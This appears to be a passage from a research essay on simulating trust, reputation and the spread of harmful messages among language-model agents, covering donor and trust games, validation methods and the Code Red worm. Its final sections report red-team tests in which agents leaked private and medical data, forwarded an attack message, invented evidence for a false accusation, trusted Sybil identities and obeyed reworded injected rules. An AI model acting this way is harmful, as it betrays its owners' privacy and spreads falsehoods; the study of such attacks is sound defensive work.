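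The condition assumes that records are accurate and that donors refuse to help cheats. If a fifth of the known records are wrong, in either direction, the requirement rises to roughly 40%. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that agents that help everybody can undermine the system. While cheats are rare, these agents earn as much as the ones that check records, so they can become common without anyone noticing a problem. If q is 0.5 in the example, cheating becomes advantageous as soon as fewer than half of the donors check records. Average helpfulness would still be close to 100% just before the collapse.

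More sophisticated rules address this by also basing an agent's reputation on whom it refused, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps its good reputation.

Groups make the problem harder. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that under every stable rule that sustains cooperation in groups, agents help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop if anyone has a bad one. If 10% of agents have a bad reputation, an agent with four partners will find that all of them have good reputations 66% of the time, but an agent with 19 partners will find this only 14% of the time. In some of these games, agents' starting reputations determine whether cooperation takes hold or collapses, so a modeller who starts everyone with a good reputation may have decided the outcome.

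### The donor game with language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop norms of cooperation themselves. Twelve agents played a game of 12 rounds. In each round, agents were paired as donor and recipient, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice. The donor saw what its recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

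Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. By the last generation, one Claude agent's strategy was to open with a 62% donation and give less to partners that had been stingy, while a GPT-4o agent opened with 6%.

The reputation condition doesn't explain the difference. With a benefit of twice the cost, q must exceed 0.5, and donors had information on their partner in 11 of 12 rounds. All three models therefore potentially had an incentive to build a good record. Meeting the condition means that a norm of helping can survive, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will discover the norm.

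Two of Claude's five runs failed to produce cooperative communities, although Vallinder and Hughes say it did so "reliably". First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the failed runs, and 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that a small difference in initial generosity could determine whether a community cooperates ten generations later.

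In the prompt, the modellers told agents to finish with as many units as possible and warned that only the better half would survive. They didn't tell agents to be generous, but they did tell them to think carefully about how much to donate to a partner without a record, which presupposes that agents would donate something.

A more serious problem is that new agents rewrote the survivors' advice. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, generosity will rise even if it brings no advantage. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule out this explanation.

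*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test such a claim by also running a neutral version of the simulation. Its 20 agents solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the neutral version, the program removed agents at random and copied random survivors, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%.

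The rise in the neutral control was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was half as large as the rise in the market. Without this control, a reader would credit the whole improvement to competition. The same control would work for the donor game, with survivors chosen at random instead of by wealth. At the published price of about $10 per Claude run, five neutral runs would have cost around $50.

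### Later studies of reputation and partner choice

Agents in the donor game saw only numbers, whereas those in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gossip. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the result shows that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if each reads the others' messages before deciding.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models and finds that reputation worked significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. Giving agents more detail about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation. Reputation also worked better when future rounds were less likely, even though this should weaken the incentive to protect a good reputation.

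The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. Timing could explain part of this, since agents without a history mostly appear early, when cooperation may be higher anyway. Still, if reputation were driving cooperation, the models should cooperate more with agents that have a good record.

In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents formed groups of four, and each decided how many of 10 units to put into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 for each unit it put in. Agents rated their group members after each round, and the ratings influenced who could form groups with whom.

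With partner choice, agents that gave less than their group received worse ratings and then had fewer chances to start a group. But partner choice hardly changed their behaviour, and it didn't consistently raise contributions across the four small models in the experiment. Letting agents talk before contributing had a much larger effect on those that had given too little.

The only change that raised contributions in all four models was to ask each agent privately, after every round, what others typically gave and what one ought to give. Agents saw their own answers in later rounds, and contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 units. The researchers added these questions to measure norms but acknowledge that the questions also act as an intervention. A modeller who surveys agents about trust during a run should therefore repeat the run without the survey.

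### Seven rounds in Light Society

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation framework called Light Society and uses it to run several trust games. In one game, the same two agents played seven rounds. The truster started each round with $10, and the program tripled whatever the truster sent to the other agent. The average amounts sent and returned both rose over the seven rounds, which Guan, He and colleagues interpret as growing trust and reciprocity.

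The framework can handle a billion agents, but this game involves only two at a time. Running more pairs makes the average more precise without adding gossip, shared records or a choice of partner, so the result shows at most that trust can grow between two agents.

The instructions also contain hints, since they told agents to consider the history of the game and gave each an example answer. In the example for trustees, the trustee returned $9 out of $15, reciprocating fairly "to encourage continued cooperation". In the example for the single-round game, the trustee returned $8 out of $15 because returning more than the truster sent seemed fair. Guan and colleagues then describe it as an emergent pattern that trusters mostly made a profit.

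The hints don't explain everything. The truster's example in the repeated game showed a transfer of only $3 and recommended slightly more caution, so copying it would not make trust rise. Trusters also sent more in the ordinary game than in a version where the trustee couldn't return anything, so the prospect of a return apparently mattered. Nor did repetition make agents more generous in every game. When Light Society agents proposed how to split 100 units over ten rounds, and the other side could reject the offer, the average offer fell from 40 to 27.

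Agents also knew that the game would end after seven rounds. The review of evolutionary game dynamics cites research in which experienced human players trusted much less when they knew the number of rounds than when the game had no fixed end. A useful follow-up would hide the number of rounds, remove the example answers and test whether both amounts still rise.

### Rival explanations and their controls

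If trust came from the agents' interactions, certain changes should destroy or redirect it. Each rival explanation predicts that trust will survive at least one of these changes.

| Rival explanation | Control | What emergent trust predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the model agreeable | Change the model; measure trust before any dealings | Trust changes with experience from different starting points |
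| The model recalls published games | Disguise the game and change its payoffs | Trust appears only where it can pay |
| Instructions hint at the outcome | Remove the hints, then reverse them | The result hardly changes |
| Trust rises with time, whatever happens | Erase memory of past rounds | The rise disappears |
| Agents trust everyone, whatever their record | Shuffle identities; add agents that exploit trust | Agents with bad records lose partners |
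| Rewriting makes strategies more generous | Choose survivors at random | Generosity stops rising |

Repeating a simulation with different models helps test the claim, because training can set a model's level of trust before any interaction. *Social Priors* (2026) had models play the truster with $10 and no record of the partner. A model called OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 on average before additional training, $3.40 after "prosocial" training and $1.10 after "antisocial" training. Both kinds of training, however, made another model send more. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures what a model expects of trustees by repeatedly showing it a few sampled past interactions and asking what a trustee will return. The modeller can then report how far trust moved from this starting point. If trust rises with only one model, the finding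 is about that model. A rise across several models is better evidence that trust emerged on its own, but not proof, because the models may have learned from similar texts.

**Disguising the game.** *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Six recent models, given only an experiment's instructions, correctly identified its purpose 65% of the time. Of the studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust that the audit could assess, only 29% went unrecognised by at least half of the models.

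Results can change when agents recognise the theory being tested. The audit repeated one experiment in which agents had to update their friendships and enmities. When they saw a full list of relationships, 61% of groups of three ended in the pattern that a well-known theory predicts. The share was 34% when they had to work out the relationships from a conversation and the theory was harder to recognise. However, a redesigned experiment on how social networks grow still produced a few agents with many friends.

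A modeller could present the trust game as a dispute over computing time and ask a separate copy of the model what the experiment is about, since asking the participating agents would alert them to the test. The modeller could also make trust pointless, for example by shrinking transfers by a fifth instead of tripling them, so that an agent that sends $10 gets back at most $8. If agents still send as much as before, they are probably repeating a familiar answer or being generous.

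As with the naming game, the origin of the behaviour matters less to an owner who only wants to know what deployed agents will do. But cooperation learned from books might fail in situations unlike those in the books, and it wouldn't be evidence that interaction creates trust.

The audit's six models judged that about half of the instructions steered agents more than necessary, although the models agreed only moderately with human judges. In one repeated experiment, removing the instruction to show confirmation bias cut the share of agents that came to believe a false story from 56% to 33%. Reversing such an instruction is a stronger test than removing it, because it shows how much a single sentence can change the result.

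**Erasing memory.** In a seven-round game, the modeller can delete the history but keep the round number. If the amounts still rise, the agents are responding to the round number or something else in the instructions, not to their partner. If agents share records, the modeller should erase private memory and shared records in separate runs to see which one trust depends on.

**Shuffling identities** attaches each record to the wrong agent. Suppose 75% of agents are helpers, and donors give 80% of the possible amount to agents with good records and 20% to agents with bad ones. The average is 65% both before and after shuffling, because the mix of good and bad records is the same. But shuffling removes the helpers' advantage of 60 percentage points over cheats, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that reputation made no difference. Over several generations, helping should also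 decline, since it no longer brings a reward.

The modeller can add agents that accept help and never return it, and others that build a good record before doing the same. Trust in these exploiters should fall while trust in everyone else survives. Language models may do badly on this test, since *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* found them too forgiving as judges of reputation and unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

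### Widespread trust and deserved trust

Even trust that passes all these tests may be misplaced, because most agents can rely on most others whether or not those others will behave well. The natural measure of whether trust is deserved is how well current trust scores predict later conduct.

Suppose a population has 90 reliable agents and 10 cheats. In one version, every agent has a trust score of 0.9, while in the other, each agent's score depends on how it behaves.

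| | Score of reliable agents | Score of cheats | Average trust | Chance of ranking a reliable agent above a cheat | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform trust | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.090 |
| Selective trust | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.023 |

Average trust is the same in both populations, but only agents in the second can tell whom to avoid. The ranking measure is how often an agent that later behaved well had a higher score than one that later cheated, with ties decided at random. The squared error compares each score with what happened, counting good conduct as 1 and cheating as 0. It also detects scores that rank agents correctly but are too high overall, such as 0.99 for reliable agents and 0.90 for cheaters.

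The scores must be recorded before the conduct they are meant to predict. Muralidharan and colleagues found that agents' ratings followed past contributions, which is a good start, but a rating can summarise the past accurately and still fail to predict the future. Scores should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that every agent will repeat its last action, because otherwise the agents' judgement adds nothing to the record of past conduct.

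Agents refuse to deal with partners they distrust, so the modeller never sees how those partners would have behaved. The modeller could find out by forcing a small random share of deals, say 5%, to go ahead regardless of trust scores. This would also reveal honest agents that the population has wrongly shut out.

Trust can also cause the behaviour it predicts. If agents behave well towards those who trust them and badly towards those who don't, the trust scores will look accurate even if they began as random numbers. To detect this, the modeller can assign random scores to some agents and check whether their behaviour changes to match. Such trust might still be useful, but it would depend on the scores staying high, and one false accusation could make a reliable agent unreliable.

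Prediction is too easy if no agent ever changes, so the test should include agents that start cheating after a long good record and deals where cheating suddenly brings a much larger gain. The modeller should report accuracy for those rounds separately, because an average over the whole run includes hundreds of routine deals, which can hide a failure in the few that matter most.

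## Checking, calibrating and reporting the simulation

The tests for emergent trust are worth running only if the program does what its author intended. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) notes that researchers could almost never replicate earlier agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to result from software bugs. The checks below are listed in order because each assumes that the earlier ones passed.

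### Cases with known answers

Verification starts with cases where the modeller already knows the answer. With no bad agents, no agent should become compromised. If every agent except the starting ones has perfect protection, the number of compromised agents should never rise. These tests are easy to pass, but they catch some basic mistakes, such as counting a protected agent as compromised because it received a harmful message.

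Random mixing is a stricter test because the program's results have to match a calculated number. With 20 random readers per message, a 10.7% success rate and 40% of agents fully protected, the branching equation gave a 42% chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak. In 1,000 runs with a large population, the program should produce about 420 outbreaks. A count outside roughly 390 to 450 suggests a mistake.

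Some bugs show up only in such numbers. In the earlier example, an agent stays compromised for 10 rounds on average and has an R of 3. If the program lets agents recover before they make their contacts, each loses one round of contacts on average and R falls to 2.7. Outbreaks still occur and look normal, but the required coverage is calculated as 63% instead of 67%.

The modeller can also test the simulation by adding a safeguard with zero effectiveness. With the same random seed, the run should be identical to one without the safeguard. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, applied this kind of test to a simulated mining settlement, which had to behave exactly as it originally did when a switch was at its null setting. Live language models rarely produce exactly the same output twice, so the modeller can temporarily replace them with scripted agents.

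### How many runs are enough

Suppose 200 runs produce no outbreak. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the runs rule out only rates above about 1.5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an outbreak.

The difference matters on a busy platform. If 100 agents a year become compromised and each has a 1.5% chance of starting an outbreak, the chance of at least one outbreak in a year is 78%.

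The runs also have to vary everything the claim covers. If all 200 runs use the same randomly generated network, they show only how often outbreaks occur on that network. A claim about a type of network requires each run to generate a new network and choose the protected and starting agents again.

The average outbreak size can be misleading. In the example with 40% coverage, 42% of runs lead to an outbreak that reaches about 41% of unprotected agents, while most of the others stop after a few agents. Hardly any runs end near the average of about 17%.

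Pooled results can also hide differences between runs. In Marsden and colleagues' settlement, a tribunal decides why parts of the mine collapsed. The researchers added a rule that let the tribunal distinguish a sudden alarm from a long-standing one, and false accusations fell from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts. They also reported each run separately. Of ten new runs, five improved and five didn't change, so the rule seems to help only in some situations.

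### Changing several settings at once

Modellers often test a conclusion by changing one setting at a time, which can miss combinations of settings that overturn it. Suppose R is 2 and a safeguard that is 90% effective covers 70% of agents. The safeguard lowers R to 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.74, so outbreaks die out. The table shows the result for other values of R and effectiveness at the same coverage.

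| Effectiveness | R = 2.0 | R = 2.3 | R = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

The result stays below 1 if only R rises to 2.6 or only effectiveness falls to 75%, but it rises above 1 if both happen together. Testing each change separately would therefore make the conclusion look robust. The report should show which combinations of R and effectiveness bring the result to 1, and how close the best estimates are to them.

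Testing every combination of settings soon takes many runs. Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, or over 200,000 runs at 200 runs per combination. That may be feasible with coded agents, but with live models the modeller can instead sample combinations at random and then concentrate the remaining runs near the boundary.

The wording of agents' instructions is also a setting that can change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their strategic personality was described in a bulleted list than when the same personality was described in ordinary prose.

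The format's effect depended heavily on the model. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a modeller who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format didn't matter. Changing how agents saw the game's history had little effect. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which of these choices mattered.

The meaning of a reversal depends on what the modeller changed. In another simulation by Ye and colleagues, 100 agents with fixed opinions interacted on a social network. Making the starting network slightly more divided by opinion raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 46% to 54%. Real networks also vary in how divided they are, so the finding limits which networks a claim about echo chambers applies to. But if switching to a bulleted list reverses a result, the result probably comes from the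 program rather than the social process.

### Risk among the unprotected

A claim of herd immunity needs a plot of the risk to unprotected agents against coverage. A flat line means protecting some agents does nothing for the rest. A falling line shows indirect protection, and the threshold is the coverage at which the risk reaches nearly zero. A rising line would mean that protection diverts harm to unprotected agents.

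The modeller should state whether the risk includes runs in which the harm never took off. In the example with 20 readers, raising coverage from 0% to 40% cuts the risk during an outbreak by about half, from 83% to 41%. If all runs count, the risk falls by about three quarters, from about 71% to 17%. Both figures are correct, but the second reduction is larger because outbreaks also become rarer.

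The right-hand side of the plot needs more runs. At 95% coverage, a population of 1,000 has only 50 unprotected agents, so the estimated risk varies much more from run to run.

### Different mechanisms, same curve

Calibration sets a simulation's parameters from measurements, ideally from the tests on live agents described earlier. Often, though, the modeller has only the record of a past outbreak and adjusts the parameters until the simulation matches it. Very different mechanisms may match that record equally well.

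Suppose an attack compromised 40% of a population before it stopped. The table gives three explanations. The first two assume random mixing. In the third, every agent read the same poisoned web page and 40% followed its instructions.

| Explanation | Random coverage needed to stop a repeat | New cases follow contact with earlier ones | Immune share of the agents that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is 1.28 and nobody is immune | 22% | Yes | 0% |
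| R is 4.0 and half the agents are immune | 50% | Yes | 83% |
| The harm came only from outside | No threshold | No | 0% |

An owner who believes the first explanation might protect 25% of agents. If the second explanation is true, R is still about 1.5 after that protection, and the attack can spread again. The final size of the outbreak can't show which explanation is right. Its speed may not either, because a lower R with quicker hand-offs can produce the same growth over time.

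The owner can use the table's other two columns to tell the explanations apart. Message logs can show whether each new case followed contact with an earlier one, and the owner can retest the agents that escaped. Requiring a simulation to reproduce several patterns at once is the idea behind pattern-oriented modelling, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005.

The modeller lists patterns from different levels, such as how one agent reacts to a betrayal, who stops dealing with whom, and how many agents end up compromised. The modeller then runs each candidate mechanism with many parameter values and discards every version that misses any pattern. Several loose patterns can together make a strict test. If a wrong version had a 20% chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, it would have a 0.16% chance of matching all four.

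Several versions of the simulation may fit the observed patterns. If they all imply that protecting 60% of agents is enough, that conclusion doesn't depend on which version is right. If their results differ, the modeller should report the difference. The modeller should also set aside at least one pattern for validation, since matching a pattern the simulation was adjusted to fit is only weak evidence for the simulation.

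### What the report should contain

Grimm and colleagues also developed the ODD protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models. The name stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. It has seven parts, which might cover the following in a simulation of trust:

| Part of ODD | What the author would describe |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The claim under test and the observations the model should reproduce |
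| Entities, state variables and scales | Agents, links and boards; trust scores and compromise states; the length of a round |
| Process overview and scheduling | The order in which agents meet, update their scores and recover |
| Design concepts | What the author wrote into the rules, what should emerge, what agents can see, and where chance enters |
| Initialisation | Starting scores, the network, bad agents and protected agents |
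| Input data | Outside data that drives the run, such as a log of real tasks |
| Submodels | The equations and parameter values for each process |

A second programmer should be able to rebuild the model from this description. The part on scheduling would show whether agents recover before or after making contacts, an ordering choice that changed R from 3 to 2.7 in the earlier example. For simulations with live language models, the description also needs to include the full instructions, the exact model version, its host, the date and the sampling settings.

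ODD describes the model, so the author still has to report how the experiment went. Marsden and colleagues, for example, fixed most of their designs and their scoring rules before collecting data, and disclosed which runs they discarded and why. They also reported that the results contradicted their central prediction twice, in opposite directions. These practices make their account more credible, although they built the settlement themselves and limit their claims to that one simulated world.

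### The dispute over believability

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 language-model simulations of human behaviour and found that 15 were validated only by subjective judgement. Researchers, paid raters or another language model decided whether the agents seemed believable. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which they recognise as progress over older agent-based models.

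Many of the objective comparisons still didn't test what the study's conclusions depended on. For example, a study of how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network might check that simulated posts read like real ones, when its conclusion depends on who sees, shares and answers them. A simulation could produce realistic posts and still get that wrong. Larooij and Törnberg want evidence of "operational validity", meaning that the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. They count tests of internal consistency as verification only.

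The earlier preprint, Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), is more critical, reporting that most of the studies rely on a single run and that none did the necessary sensitivity analysis. It attributes this to cost, which is only partly convincing. The journal version estimates that a simple simulation with 100,000 short model calls costs about $5 per run at the cheapest rates of June 2025. At that price, 200 runs would cost $1,000, which could explain why a study lacked a full sweep but hardly explains why it stopped at one run.

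*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problems with simulating human research subjects are tractable, and cites successful comparisons with human data. In one study of 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects after correction for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople's predictions. In another, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as well as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

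These results are a good answer to the criticism that such simulations rest only on believability. However, they concern how individuals respond to a question or an experiment, and a population of individually accurate agents can still be inaccurate once the agents influence one another. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, and call on researchers to publish predictions before collecting the human data.

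Later work mostly tries to match the strength of a claim to the evidence for it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should define which claims the method can reliably support, particularly because simulated people differ so little from one another. Ye and colleagues require modest checks when a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is used to support a causal claim, and the strongest when it is used to give policy advice. The validation protocol in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds coherence checks for language-model agents to established methods for validating simulations.

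Part of this dispute doesn't apply to populations of AI agents. If the real agents are language models, the simulated ones need to resemble the deployed agents rather than people, so the modeller should use the same models, instructions, tools and kinds of task. The criticisms of single runs, missing sweeps and irrelevant comparisons still apply in full. The simulation may also have too little variety, because a thousand copies of one model with similar instructions may behave much more alike than agents with a thousand different owners.

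### Auditing an "empirically validated" simulation

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams: An Empirically-Validated Framework* (Kalluri, 2026) describes a coded simulation of people working with robots. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which depends on the robots' successes and failures and on how they communicate. The benchmark is a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pooled studies of how strongly different factors correlate with people's trust in robots.

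Kalluri varied each of eight factors across ten levels, ran the simulation 50 times at each level, and calculated the factor's correlation with trust. A factor passed if its correlation fell within the meta-analysis's 95% confidence interval.

| Factor | Meta-analysis (95% interval) | Simulation | Within interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reliability | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.59 | Yes |
| Transparency | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.38 | Yes |
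| Communication | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.41 | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.34 | No |
| Human expertise | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.14 | No |
| Collaboration rate | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.38) | 0.39 | No |
| Tendency to trust | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Experience with robots | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.06 | No |

Four of the eight factors passed, but two of them, transparency and the tendency to trust, passed by only 0.01. With 500 runs per factor, chance alone could move a correlation by several hundredths, so these two might fail if the test were repeated.

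The correlations also depend on how widely Kalluri varied each factor. If reliability had covered half the range and everything else had stayed the same, its correlation would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.59, assuming a straight-line relationship. For a fair comparison, the simulation should vary reliability about as much as the human studies did.

Kalluri relies more on the order of the factors, for which the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.833. The published figures give about 0.79, and the benchmarks have only four distinct values, so there is little order to reproduce. The comparison supports the claim that reliability matters most, but not the paper's statement that transparency, communication and warmth come next, because collaboration ranks third in the simulation, ahead of transparency and warmth.

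The test isn't fully independent either, because Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust grows and how much more a failure counts than a success. Reproducing other figures from that source is some evidence that the model is reasonable, but comparing the model with data from studies outside the meta-analysis would be a stronger test.

The simulation clearly failed to match the paper's benchmark of 1.5 for the ratio of trust lost to trust gained, averaging only 0.31. Kalluri interprets this as a discovery that trust gains can outweigh losses when failures are rare and trust can be repaired. But rare failures can't explain the result at 30% reliability. If trust changed only after successes and failures, and each failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success, the ratio there would be about 3.5. The simulation gave 0.53, so something other than good performance must be building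 much of the trust. It may be the robots' communication, but the paper has no evidence that real people respond to it that strongly.

The most striking finding is that the most productive team had the lowest trust and the least productive team the highest. Their starting points account for much of this:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
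| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | +18 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | +3 |

Trust rose most with the most reliable robots, so the final levels differ mainly because 2,000 simulated minutes were too short to erase the starting difference. Kalluri's sensitivity analysis is otherwise fairly thorough, with 2,430 runs that vary four factors together, but the paper reports no runs that vary starting trust. Starting every scenario at a trust score of 50 would be an easy test of the finding.

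Kalluri reports the failed comparisons and has published the code, which makes an audit like this possible. The evidence supports using the simulation to explore how reliability and communication might affect human trust in robots, but not to predict how much a particular team will trust its robots. Because the benchmark concerns people, it isn't evidence about trust between AI agents.

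## Comparing the simulation with deployed networks

Epidemic equations have matched a real outbreak of harmful software before. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver showed in 2002 that a very simple equation fitted most of the rise:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per hour early in the outbreak. They estimated K at 1.8. At that rate the infected share doubles every 23 minutes at first and takes about five hours to go from 1% to 99%.

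The equation worked because Code Red met its assumptions. Each copy tried internet addresses at random, so the machines mixed at random, and a server either had the flaw or didn't. But the equation also predicts that infections stay at their peak, whereas the worm's activity fell in the last hours before it switched itself off at midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley, also in 2002, fit the data more closely by including owners who patched or disconnected their machines and network congestion from the worm's traffic, which slowed every copy. They set the strength of both effects after seeing the data, so their model plausibly explains the decline but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

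AI agents are harder to model than the Code Red worm because they choose whom to contact and can revise their decisions. There is also far less data on them, and it comes mainly from two deliberate tests, one accident and an audit of testing software.

### A hundred agents on one platform

The agents on Microsoft Research's internal platform ran on OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents had accumulated weeks of conversations by the time of the tests.

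In one test, the testers sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. All six agents disclosed private data, and each chose another agent to pass the message to. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits.

All six agents complied, but that result is consistent with a wide range of compliance rates. If each agent had a 61% chance of complying, all six would still comply about one time in twenty. The rate matters a lot because each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so a single refusal would end the chain. In a large population, such a chain would compromise 1.6 agents on average at a compliance rate of 61%, and 99 agents at a rate of 99%.

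The message returned to its starting point after six hops, apparently after visiting each of the six agents once. If the agents had picked their targets at random, the message would have reached all six without a repeat only about 4% of the time. They probably avoided agents that had already taken part, which makes a message spread more efficiently than it would under random mixing.

In another test, the testers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of those comments. Some agents invented evidence against the accused. One agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

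A typical simulation of a trust rule fixes the share of slanderers before the run. On this platform, agents that nobody had told to lie became slanderers once others seemed to agree with the accusation. A simulation with 5 slanderers among 100 agents could therefore have the right number of attackers and still badly underestimate the number of false reports. The 42 commenters were also not independent witnesses, since most of them were reacting to the same thread.

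Checking with others didn't reliably help. The testers registered three Sybil identities that vouched for one another, and many agents tried to verify a request by asking these identities, then disclosed private information. In another test, an agent disclosed its owner's medical details to a second agent, which relayed them to the testers, so a log of the testers' own contacts would have listed only the second agent.

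### The agents that grew cautious

A few agents on the platform became wary without specific instructions to do so. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the norm before facing any attack.

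This is the closest thing to herd immunity that anyone has reported in a live network of AI agents. But Microsoft Research mainly describes direct protection spreading from agent to agent, not a lower risk for agents that never read the post or ignored it.

Those agents may well have become safer too, since an agent that refuses a message usually doesn't forward it. Suppose 60% of agents read the manifesto and half of the readers become fully resistant. That 30% coverage would reduce an R of 1.3 to 0.91, which would stop the outbreak, but it would reduce an R of 3 only to 2.1. Microsoft Research doesn't report the share of agents that became cautious, the success rates before and after, or the outcomes for the rest, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

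The agents may instead have refused because they remembered the earlier attacks or because the later attacks were less convincing. The platform's owner could test whether the post caused the refusals by hiding it from a random half of the agents and repeating the attacks. If the agents that can't see the post also become safer than agents on a copy of the platform without it, they have indirect protection.

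The manifesto and the false accusation both spread because votes made the posts more visible and other agents then adopted their messages. An owner who strengthens this process to spread caution would also make it easier to spread slander, so a simulation should include both kinds of post.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents could run commands and had email, a chat server and lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

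One episode resembles the spread of caution at Microsoft. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. Later, in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other about the researcher's pattern of requests, and the other announced that it would stop complying. However, Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files, so it may have forgotten the policy by the next conversation. A modeller who counted such announcements as protection would overestimate how many agents were protected. Attacking the agent again in a later conversation would be a more reliable test.

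The same two agents also rejected a false claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was poor. They checked the claim by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. If the claim had been true, both would have made the same mistake. A simulation that treated them as two independent safeguards would overestimate how well they protect the network.

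In another case, an agent followed rules in an online document that a researcher could edit. It refused to act on harmful rules about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal and eventually succeeded in every case. The agent also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to broadcast a message designed to spread itself, even when the tester disguised the instructions. Shapira and colleagues warn against reading too much into such refusals, because several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way. The team was looking for vulnerabilities and didn't try to estimate how common they are, so a modeller can use the results to decide what to include in a simulation but not to set its parameter values.

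People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, so how often they contacted each other depended largely on how busy the researchers were. A simulation in which every agent contacts others each round would be a poor model of this network.

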